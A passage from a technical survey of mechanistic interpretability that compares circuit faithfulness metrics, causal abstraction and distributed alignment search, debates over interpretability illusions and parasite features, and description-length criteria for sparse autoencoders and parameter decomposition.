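The score also depends on whether researchers average the margins before computing a percentage, or compute a percentage for each sentence and then average. Suppose a model has margins of 4.0 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has margins of 3.0 and 1.0 (again invented numbers). The circuit's average margin is 2.0 and the model's is 2.25, so the circuit recovers 89%. But the percentages for the individual sentences are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins first. When Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each sentence instead, the result was substantially higher, and a few sentences reached tens of thousands of percent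 because the ratio becomes very large when the full model's margin is close to zero. Percentages also varied widely among ordinary sentences, so the 87% partly comes from averaging sentences where the circuit's margin is larger than the model's with others where it is smaller.

The other common decision is between logit difference and KL divergence. Logit difference makes it easy to measure each head's contribution, because each head adds a roughly fixed amount to it. It is also unaffected by anything that raises both names' logits equally. But if a run starts out favouring the wrong answer, an intervention that damages the model indiscriminately will weaken that answer and look like an improvement. A circuit that omits half of the helpful heads and all of the harmful ones may also appear to recover the full behaviour.

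KL divergence compares the whole output distribution and penalises any departure from the model's output, in either direction. But it also counts many changes unrelated to the task. Where measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most, though they call the distortion from harmful heads an unsolved problem.

Measuring effects by raw probability can change where a mechanism appears to be. In the fact-recall experiments on GPT-2 XL in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), MLP layers at the last token of the subject stood out much more with probability than with logit difference.

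### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

All these comparisons assume that, of two circuits of the same size, the one with higher faithfulness reproduces the model better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 14 tasks. Four, including IOI, involve trained language models with published circuits, and the other ten use small semi-synthetic models with known circuits.

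They scored every circuit on faithfulness and behaviour. The faithfulness score was the circuit's KL divergence from the intact model on 100 prompts, negated so that higher is better. The behavioural score was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts, including when the model was wrong. The exception was the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 small completes a span of years and any final year later than the first counted as right. They called a pair of circuits *misranked* when the one with the higher faithfulness had the lower behavioural score.

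First they made circuits without any search, by replacing part of a known circuit, from one component up to three quarters of it, with components from outside it. Measuring faithfulness by resampling misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four language-model tasks. On Greater-Than, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs, compared with 4.4% for resampling. In the pairs that zero ablation misranked, the circuit with the higher faithfulness was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate. In comparisons between the published IOI circuit and edited versions of it, however, zero ablation misranked 3.9% of pairs and mean ablation 33.9%.

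Geng and colleagues then compared pairs of circuits found by four automated methods: ACDC, EAP-IG, EAP (a simpler version of EAP-IG), and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. Both circuits in a pair came from the same method and were the same size. On the four language-model tasks, the share of pairs that resampling misranked ranged from 13.2% for Edge-SP to 24.4% for EAP-IG.

These rates sound worse than they are, because in the misranked pairs the preferred circuit matched the model on only one or two percentage points fewer answers on average. With 100 test prompts, some of those differences are probably due to chance. KL divergence and the share of matching answers also measure different things, so they would sometimes disagree even without sampling error. But in 144 comparisons of discovered circuits on the language-model tasks, across the three types of ablation, KL divergence,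 logit difference and probability difference all favoured a circuit that was at least five percentage points worse.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call *context distortion*. A circuit's parts normally receive signals from the rest of the network. Ablation replaces those signals, so a circuit may score well because it tolerates the replacements, even if it reproduces the model less closely.

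To test this, they chose 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts. In 53 pairs, both circuits came from an automated method, and in the other 47, one was the published or known circuit. For each pair, they searched for a set of ablated connections that would correct the ranking if their original signals were restored in both circuits. They then checked the same connections on the other prompts. Restoring the connections corrected 96 of the 100 rankings, and in 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they had defined was enough.

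The test shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. It is weaker evidence that they caused the original mistakes, because the search tried up to 50 times per pair to produce the desired ranking. To judge the 96, we would want to know how often the same search could overturn a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may also supply information that a circuit would not have computed by itself.

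They counted a circuit as better if its answers matched the model's more often. To get those answers, they had to run the circuit with something in place of the missing parts, and they always used resampling. The jump on Greater-Than therefore shows that rankings under zero ablation disagree with rankings under resampling, not that zero ablation was wrong. Measuring behaviour under zero ablation might have reversed the verdict on some pairs. The rates under resampling are less open to this objection because both scores use the same type of ablation, but even there, a circuit can give the same answers as the model by a different mechanism.

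### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in only 884 of the 100,000 IOI sentences in Zhang and colleagues' test set, so an average over all the sentences contains almost no information about its mistakes. But a mechanistic account is supposed to describe what the model does, including its mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how often a circuit picks the same name as the model, separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong. Under mean ablation, the four circuits in the table above matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The published circuit had a high $F$ of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of GPT-2 small's errors, and it gave the right name in the other 84.8%. A program that always picked the right name would match all of the model's correct answers and none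 of its errors. By this measure, the published circuit is more like that program than like the model.

A preference for right answers during the search can't be the whole explanation, because the three automated methods searched for circuits that match the model's full output distribution and did not reward correctness as such. Giving the errors half the total weight during an ACDC search raised the share of matched errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

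Adding parts did help. Zhang and colleagues started from the published circuit and searched for more heads, at particular token positions, that would reproduce more errors without losing many correct answers. They made 63 additions. On 26,000 new sentences with 225 errors, the share of matched errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

Adding more parts could have helped regardless of which parts were added, so the researchers also tried random additions with the same structure. These matched between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors. Shifting the published circuit's output towards the repeated name by a fixed amount matched only 20.4%.

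The added heads reveal that in some sentences, the object that changes hands affects which name GPT-2 small picks, an influence the original account leaves out. Zhang and colleagues took 137 errors that the extended circuit newly reproduced and replaced what the added heads read from the object, such as "bone", with what they would have read from "snack". The circuit then gave the right name in 107 cases. When the researchers held the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed during the swap, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads, which in the 2022 account respond only to the repeated name and its position.

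Errors might also be hard to reproduce just because the model is nearly undecided on them, so any disturbance flips the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing errors with correct answers that had a similarly small margin between the top two candidates. On IOI, every circuit still matched more of the correct answers than the errors under every type of ablation, though the pairing narrowed several of these gaps. Under mean ablation, the gap for the EAP-IG circuit shrank from 57.4 to 39.5 percentage points, while the published circuit still matched 94.9% of the paired correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors.

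On other tasks, small margins sometimes explain the whole gap. On the harder questions in ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers but only 46.7% of those with small margins, which is lower than the 54.9% it matched among the errors. But on the easier questions, several circuits in Gemma-2-2B still had gaps of 15 to 21 points after the pairing. Poor agreement on errors is therefore a sign of a missing mechanism only after researchers have ruled out small margins as the whole explanation, as they could for IOI.

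### Which disputes a faithfulness score can settle

Two accounts that list the same parts and connections propose the same circuit, so they get the same faithfulness score under every ablation, no matter how much their algorithms differ. Faithfulness can therefore only help with disputes about which parts and connections are involved. It cannot decide between the two XOR accounts that swap the roles of neurons P and Q, or between the names-only and copy suppression accounts of head 10.7.

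When two accounts list different components, a higher score for one circuit is evidence for its account if the circuits are the same size and the lead holds under several ablations and output measures. The evidence is stronger if the circuit also reproduces the model's errors. But a higher score doesn't refute the rival account, because the model may contain both mechanisms and either might be enough alone. Researchers can check this by removing one circuit from the full model and testing whether the other still produces the behaviour.

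A low score is also ambiguous, since the replacement values may disturb the parts on a correct list. Small differences between scores are weak evidence for choosing one account over another. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that parts outside it may still handle unusual inputs or keep the computation stable. Two accounts in that range both leave a good deal unexplained, and they may disagree about the unexplained part, as accounts of IOI did about the influence of the object. When accounts share the same parts, researchers have to change the information inside those parts and see which account predicts the model's new output.

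## Testing accounts by predicting the effect of interventions

Suppose a network takes three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs their sum. Two researchers agree that a group of neurons in a middle layer matters for the answer, but they disagree about what the group holds. On the first account, it holds $a + b$ and the network adds $c$ later. On the second, it holds $b + c$ and the network adds $a$ later. Ablating the group would make the answer wrong on either account, so the researchers need an interchange intervention to decide between them.

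On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. If the researchers copy the activation at the site from a run on the source input (4, 5, 9), the first account predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 and the second predicts 1 + 5 + 9 = 15.

| What the site holds | Output after copying from (4, 5, 9) | Output after copying from (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 12 | 12 |
| $b + c$ | 15 | 12 |
| $a + b + c$ | 18 | 15 |
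| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

An output of 12 after copying from (4, 5, 9) rules out every account in the table except the first. Copying from (4, 5, 6) doesn't distinguish the first two accounts, because both predict 12. These two accounts make the same prediction whenever $a$ and $c$ change by the same amount between base and source, and in this example both change by 3. If the researchers draw every number at random from 1 to 10, the two predictions match in about 7% of base-source pairs.

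Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with this adding network and the source (4, 5, 6), which is enough for their purpose because they consider only the first account. An algorithm is a **causal abstraction** of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching site in the network:

$$A_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) \quad \text{for every base } b \text{ and source } s.$$

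The left side is the algorithm's output on $b$ when its variable $V$ is set to the value $V$ has on $s$. The right side is the network's output on $b$ when the site $L$ is set to the activation $L$ has on $s$. The account's alignment map has to specify which site corresponds to which variable, because agreement under matching interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026).

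This is a stricter standard than showing that the site contains the information. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity from activations, can succeed on information that the network never uses. Watching the network's ordinary behaviour is not enough either. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) proves this for networks that answer questions about images of digits. Any account an auditor chooses from observations alone, however many, mispredicts at least 36% of the interventions on some network that fits the same observations.

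Real networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers report IIA over a set $D$ of pairs:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big].$$

To interpret a score, we need to know how a wrong account would score on the same pairs. If the site in the adding network holds $a + b$, the $b + c$ account still scores about 7% on random pairs and would score 100% on a set of sources like (4, 5, 6). When a task has only two plausible answers, as IOI does, a wrong account can be right about half the time. Researchers should therefore compare rival accounts on the pairs where their predictions differ.

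### Learning where a variable sits

Like a feature, a variable may correspond to a few directions in activation space instead of its own group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced **distributed alignment search** (DAS), which learns these directions. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the intervention is

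$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v,$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source. It replaces the part of the base activation that lies along $v$ and keeps the rest. The search has four steps.

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer and a number of directions.
2. For many pairs of inputs, compute what the algorithm would output if the variable took its value from the source.
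3. Adjust the directions by gradient descent until copying them makes the network produce those outputs. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. Measure IIA on new pairs.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method so that it also learns how many directions to copy.

A low IIA counts against the account only for the site and number of directions tested, and the network could still run the same algorithm elsewhere. A high IIA may not rule out a more detailed account. The original DAS paper found a perfect alignment for a variable that records whether one word entails another, but then found that the representation could be broken down into parts that encode the identities of the words. So the perfect score did not show that the network had computed the relation at that point and discarded the words.

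In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran a version of the adding example on a real model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10, then used DAS at every layer to look for each number, each partial sum and the total. They could locate the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. Between these layers, the sum of the first two numbers scored higher than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while it processes the second. But no partial sum predicted the effects of all the interventions there. A researcher who compared only $a + b$ with $b + c$ would be right to prefer $a + b$, but that account would still fail on many inputs.

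The account in which the site holds the total scored 100% at every layer. Its only variable is the answer, so it predicts only that copying enough of the source's activation will produce the source's answer. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model because it specifies no intermediate steps. A higher IIA is therefore a reason to prefer one account over another only if the two are similarly strong claims.

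### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

In causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, researchers swap activations that an account treats as equivalent and check whether the behaviour stays the same. If the site in the adding network holds only $a + b$, any two inputs with the same $a + b$ should have interchangeable activations there. For example, the first two numbers add up to 9 in both the base input (4, 5, 3), whose total is 12, and the source input (2, 7, 8). On the first account, replacing the base's activation at the site with the source's should therefore leave the output at 12. On the second account, it should change the output to 4 + 7 + 8 = 19.

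The full procedure makes such swaps throughout the network at once. It also replaces every activation that the account treats as irrelevant with one from a random input. An account that places the sum at the wrong site usually fails this test, because the replacements overwrite the site that carries the sum.

Causal scrubbing can reject an account that leaves out a distinction the network relies on, but it is much worse at rejecting one that adds distinctions the network doesn't make. Suppose a researcher claims that the site holds $a$ and $b$ separately when it holds only their sum. This account permits swaps only between inputs with the same $a$ and the same $b$. These inputs also have the same sum, so the output stays the same and the account passes. An interchange intervention on $a$ alone would expose the mistake, because no swap within the site can change $a$ while leaving $b$ as it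 was.

### Why unrestricted maps make every account pass

DAS uses linear alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if researchers allow any invertible map. Such a map converts an activation into a new list of variables. The researcher replaces one variable with its value from the source input, then applies the inverse map to convert the list back into an activation.

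They proved that, with no further limits on the map, any algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always lead to different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match them to the steps of the algorithm.
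- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions whose values come from actual inputs, the kind researchers normally run. Sutter and colleagues consider its conditions reasonable. For instance, they show that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets the second condition, if we ignore rounding.

The conditions allow the map itself to compute what the account says the network computes. If an activation still identifies the whole input, the map can compute any variable from it, whether or not the network does. Because each output can be produced by some activation, the inverse map can select one that produces the output the algorithm requires. In the adding network, copying from (4, 5, 9) would produce 12 with one map and 15 with another. Both accounts would then have an IIA of 100%, each with its own map.

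The proof shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train them. They used IOI and an algorithm whose single inner variable records whether the order of the names is ABAB or ABBA ("Juana and Kristi ... Kristi gave it to" is ABBA). The models were Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the maps were reversible neural networks. Randomly initialised models of every size reached an IIA of 100% on test pairs, although they cannot do the task and so do not meet the fifth condition.

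Simpler maps were enough for trained models. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn indirect object identification (IOI) at around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers gave nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) throughout training, including before the first step, but maps with one or two layers did so only later. Linear maps were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The complexity of the map needed for high IIA therefore distinguishes the trained model from the untrained one, while IIA with a powerful map does not.

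Even powerful maps did not always reach a high IIA. On the task with two pairs of shapes, Sutter and colleagues tested the account that a small network copies the first item to an inner variable. IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. They suspect that their nonlinear map was too small, since the network does seem to encode the item.

### Restricting the map or requiring generalisation

One response is to allow only linear maps, which removes the freedom that the proof needs. Researchers may then miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss small recurrent networks that encode variables this way, though they knew of no such variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues accept the restriction where researchers have independent reasons to expect linear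 encoding. Without such reasons, they see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. They also found that the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

The other response is to require the alignment to work on new kinds of input. In a further IOI experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and IIA was low. The earlier tests also used new pairs, but they did not require the map to work on names absent from its training data.

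Geiger, Harding and Icard base their reply on generalisation. They accept that a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers, in a minimal sense, because the map gives researchers control over the output. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network, because a good explanation should help researchers predict the network's behaviour on untried inputs or after further training. A map tailored to particular inputs is unlikely to help with that. They cite work by Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task. In one such task, the model has to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version might give the price in Turkish lira.

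This suggests that researchers can compare two accounts by training an alignment map for each on one kind of input and testing both maps on another. The result will depend on which new inputs they choose. Geiger and colleagues accept this because they think whether an explanation is good depends partly on what people want to predict.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Linear maps can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

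$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second could affect the output but is dormant (always zero). If the base is $x = 1$ and the source is $x = 5$, copying along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. Copying the third unit would have given the same output. The intervention used variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit, and someone who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction carries the signal.

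Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers that receive their position signal, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction among that MLP's neurons, and another in the residual stream, that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They measured how much copying the value along each direction reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

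| Copied activation | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The third row tests for the illusion. The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues argue that if the direction carried the signal, removing the part of it that lies in those dimensions should make little difference. When they removed that part, most of the effect disappeared. Copying the whole layer also failed to move the model towards the wrong name, even though the layer includes the direction that DAS found.

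Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) and see such directions as part of how networks represent information. They argue that activations normally vary along dimensions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation will often lie partly in those dimensions and fail the test.

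Wu and colleagues support this with the three-unit network. When they removed the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, copying along the remainder gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the direction that carries the signal. But the result is 1.8 only because the remainder is shorter than length 1, and Makelov and colleagues define the intervention with vectors of length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling the remainder to that length to strengthen their objection, but it brings the output back to 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 when its disconnected part is removed and the remainder is rescaled, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

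Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in the toy network are partly arbitrary, because rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. An equivalent rotation in GPT-2 small would have to mix the MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream, which is a separate component. Alternatively, the MLP layer may contain two copies of the position signal that normally cancel out, and DAS may have isolated one of them. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair.

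Wu and colleagues also object that flipping 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, since their own studies often reach an IIA of around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the other measure because several components usually share a signal, and three components with an effect this large would reliably flip the answer. Anyone who required a high IIA, or who also copied the whole layer, would reject the account that this MLP layer carries the position signal, so both sides' standards lead to the same conclusion. The experiment still shows that DAS can find a direction with a large effect in a layer that does not have that effect when the whole layer is copied.

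### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which requiring a high IIA would not have been enough. It begins with a thought experiment about a language model that chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. A direction in the model's activations controls this choice. The thought experiment then adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour stays the same. Yet a linear map can join the new neuron to the direction that controls the verb. Copying the value along this joint direction from a sentence about a woman to one about a man then changes "is" to "are", as if gender controlled the number of the verb.

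A **parasite feature** combines a direction that separates the inputs by some property with an unrelated direction that steers the output, and the alignment map links the two. Makelov and colleagues' illusion is a special case. In general, the model may use both directions for other purposes, so checking for disconnected or dormant directions will not detect every parasite. Checking whether the intervention produces activations that the model never reaches by itself, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies, will also miss some parasites, because a parasite can lead to an activation that is normal for some other input.

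Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create a parasite whenever the steering direction exists and the two groups of inputs separate cleanly enough along the other direction, with little spread within each group. Under stricter conditions, they prove a similar result for rotations, the maps standard DAS uses.

The experiments used maps that are only slightly more flexible than rotations, because they can also stretch and skew two of the dimensions. In Pythia-1b, one such map was trained on the false account that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Copying the resulting feature strongly shifted the model between singular and plural verbs. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

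The second experiment concerned an account that researchers had seriously proposed, which is included in the MIB benchmark. On this account, a model has a variable for the carry in addition, such as the one carried from the units to the tens in 27 + 64. Replacing the variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers had failed to locate the variable in Llama-3.1-8B using rotations, although the model gets more than 99% of these sums right. With the more flexible map, the intervention produced the predicted changes, most successfully in layer 20.

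To see what the map had learned, the researchers moved activations around in its two-dimensional space and recorded the model's answers. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while moving along the other changed the answer by ten. When they instead trained a map on ordinary subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated the inputs could line up with the one that changed the output. Removing both dimensions of the carry space from the model lowered accuracy on the sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Maps of the same type could even use the carry to change answers by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do.

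The gender experiment is the clearest demonstration because nothing in English would lead the model to work that way, but no researcher would propose that account. The carry experiment matters more in practice, but its evidence is less direct. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model may have compensated for the missing dimensions. A right angle between two directions also suggests, but does not prove, that the model uses them separately. Finally, the experiment does not rule out a genuine carry variable elsewhere in Llama.

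Researchers can guard against parasites by training the same kind of map on an account they know to be false. If the false account scores as well as the one being tested, the score is not evidence for either. The interventions that failed to distinguish between the accounts of permutation networks had the same problem.

### Finding the inputs on which an account holds

Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an account that correctly predicts 70% of interventions is mostly right or completely misleading. They propose using different accounts for different inputs. When GPT-2 small evaluated short logical formulas, one combination of two accounts predicted every intervention within a set that covered 88% of the inputs. Each account alone could cover less than half. But there were only 64 inputs, and the procedure used the intervention results to assign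 them to accounts.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add a check on new inputs. They keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly and find an alignment by DAS or a similar method. They then link two inputs if copying in both directions gives the outputs that the account predicts, and search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. They train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If the classifier succeeds, the groups reflect a real difference between inputs rather than chance results in one sample.

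In their first test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate "($p$ and $q$) or $r$", where each letter stands for a comparison between two tokens. The formula "($p$ or $r$) and ($q$ or $r$)" always gives the same answer, so we can't tell from the model's outputs which of the two it computes. They started with the account that a certain site in layer 7 holds the final answer. This account had an IIA of about 0.78. In nearly all the inputs where it worked, "$p$ and $q$" was false, which makes the answer equal to $r$. This suggested that the site holds $r$, and that the account should include "$p$ and $q$" as a separate variable.

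A new search located "$p$ and $q$" almost perfectly at another site, and repeating the grouping for an earlier site revealed $p$. Li and colleagues conclude that the model uses the first formula. The site for "$p$ and $q$" is the most useful evidence because only the first formula includes that step, while both formulas use $p$ and $r$.

The second test concerned how Gemma-2-2B-Instruct retrieves facts from a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer". According to the account being tested, the model first works out the position of the relevant statement and then looks up the answer there. Only 24% of input pairs behaved as predicted. Grouping the inputs showed that the account works for the first three statements and the last one but fails for the six in between. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by inspecting each position. A classifier given only the position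 selected inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used SAE features reached 98%. The inputs in the successful group come from different positions, so the account correctly predicted a change in the answer for many of these interventions.

The third test shows how a high score within a group can mislead. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language spoken in a city separately from its country, continent and time zone. IIA on new pairs was only 14.3%. The grouping produced one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. But copying the language from one Spanish-speaking city to another should leave the model's answer unchanged whether or not the subspace represents language. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general. Even for English and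 Spanish, the 98% is weak evidence that it represents the language, because almost none of the pairs within a group test whether the answer changes when the language does.

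## Comparing accounts by how short a description they give

Researchers can fit almost any result by adding exceptions to a rule, extra parts to a circuit, or separate accounts for more groups of inputs. Each addition makes the description longer, so description length can help researchers choose between accounts that do equally well on ablations and interventions.

### The two-part code

Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed, the best account of some data is the one that minimises

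$$L(\text{account}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{account}).$$

The first term is the length of the account in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to correct its errors.

For example, a network might receive two numbers from 0 to 112 and output their sum modulo 113, so 100 and 50 give 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs. The table compares three invented accounts of the network's answers.

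| Account | Bits to state it | Bits to correct it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of every answer | 87,000 | 0 | 87,000 |
| Short rule, wrong on 2% of pairs | 200 | 5,200 | 5,400 |
| Longer rule, always right | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

Each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so the full list takes about 87,000 bits. The short rule fails on about 255 pairs, and each exception takes 13.6 bits to identify the pair and 6.8 bits to give the right answer. The exact rule is ten times as long as the short one, but it gives a shorter total description because it has no exceptions. The short rule would give the shorter total only if it failed on fewer than 88 pairs, or about 0.7% of all pairs.

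### Two mechanisms with the same outputs

The data in this example are the network's outputs, so the totals contain no information about how the network produces them. Suppose the 2,000-bit rule turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and reads off the answer. A rival 300-bit rule adds the numbers and subtracts 113 if the result is 113 or more. Both rules are always right, so the comparison favors the 300-bit rule even if the network actually uses angles. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues make the same criticism in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), where they complain that methods that explain only a model's outputs give the same explanation for two models with different mechanisms.

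Researchers can separate the mechanisms only if the data includes something from inside the network. Suppose they record one neuron's activation on every pair, at 8 bits each. Listing these values takes about 102,000 bits. If the angle account can predict all of them for another 100 bits, its total is 2,100. If the subtraction account doesn't help predict them, its total is over 102,000. The angle account then gives a much shorter description overall, even though its rule is longer.

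Researchers have applied this idea both to activations and to weights.

### Choosing among sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually train SAEs to keep the number of active features low. A larger dictionary of more specialised features makes this easier, so the pressure for sparsity alone gives no reason to stop enlarging it. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose minimising description length instead. They imagine using the SAE to send a layer's activations to someone else. The sender transmits the dictionary of directions once, then the active features and their strengths for every token. If $L_0$ features out of $D$ are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, a token costs at most about

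$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

For an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits for each feature's strength, describing one token's activations takes 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at 7 bits each would take 5,376. The dictionary adds about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number, but the total saved exceeds that after roughly 39,000 tokens.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the sparsest possible dictionary, which has one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. They calculate that this code needs 13,993 bits per token, but they seem to have multiplied the two bracketed terms in their formula. Adding them gives about 2,006. The SAE's advantage is therefore much smaller than the paper reports, and the SAE also loses 7% of the variance in the activations, which the other two codes preserve. A better argument against the sparsest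 dictionary is the number of bits needed to send the dictionary itself, which would have around $10^{602}$ entries.

A lossy code can always be made shorter by losing more information, so Ayonrinde and colleagues first fix the largest acceptable error. They then train SAEs of various sizes that stay within it, round the strengths as coarsely as the error allows, and choose the SAE with the shortest code. On images of handwritten digits, narrow SAEs with many active features learned small fragments of digits, and wide SAEs with few active features learned something close to whole digits. The shortest code came from an SAE between these extremes, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Because these SAEs described images rather than a network's activations, the result is evidence that short codes can find parts that make sense to people, but not that a network uses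 those parts.

The method also gives a rule for *feature splitting*, where a larger SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. An SAE can learn A and B, or it can learn three features that never occur together: A alone, B alone, and both. The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, so it is always the better choice by sparsity. It is the better choice by description length only if A and B occur together often enough. If they are independent, describing the two features takes 0.94 bits per token and describing the three takes 0.95. If they occur together on 8% of tokens, the three features take only 0.69 bits.

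These lengths hold only if the sender codes each feature separately. If the sender coded all the features jointly, the two versions would have the same length, because they carry the same information. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify separate coding by arguing that people can understand an explanation only if they can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. Their rule for splitting therefore depends on this claim about human understanding as well as on the data.

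### Splitting a network's parameters into simple pieces

An SAE describes the activations that a network produces, but the weights determine how it produces them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore decompose the weights. They treat all of a network's parameters as one vector and look for pieces that add up to it. The network should need only a few pieces for any one input, and each piece should be as simple as possible. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, but a single piece could still contain all the relevant weights.

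They derive the last two properties from description length. For a given input, the cost is

$$\sum_{\text{active pieces}} \big(\log_2 C + \alpha r\big),$$

where $C$ is the number of pieces, $r$ is a piece's total rank and $\alpha$ is the number of bits per unit of rank. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction. Naming a piece takes $\log_2 C$ bits, so it saves bits to merge two pieces that the network nearly always uses together.

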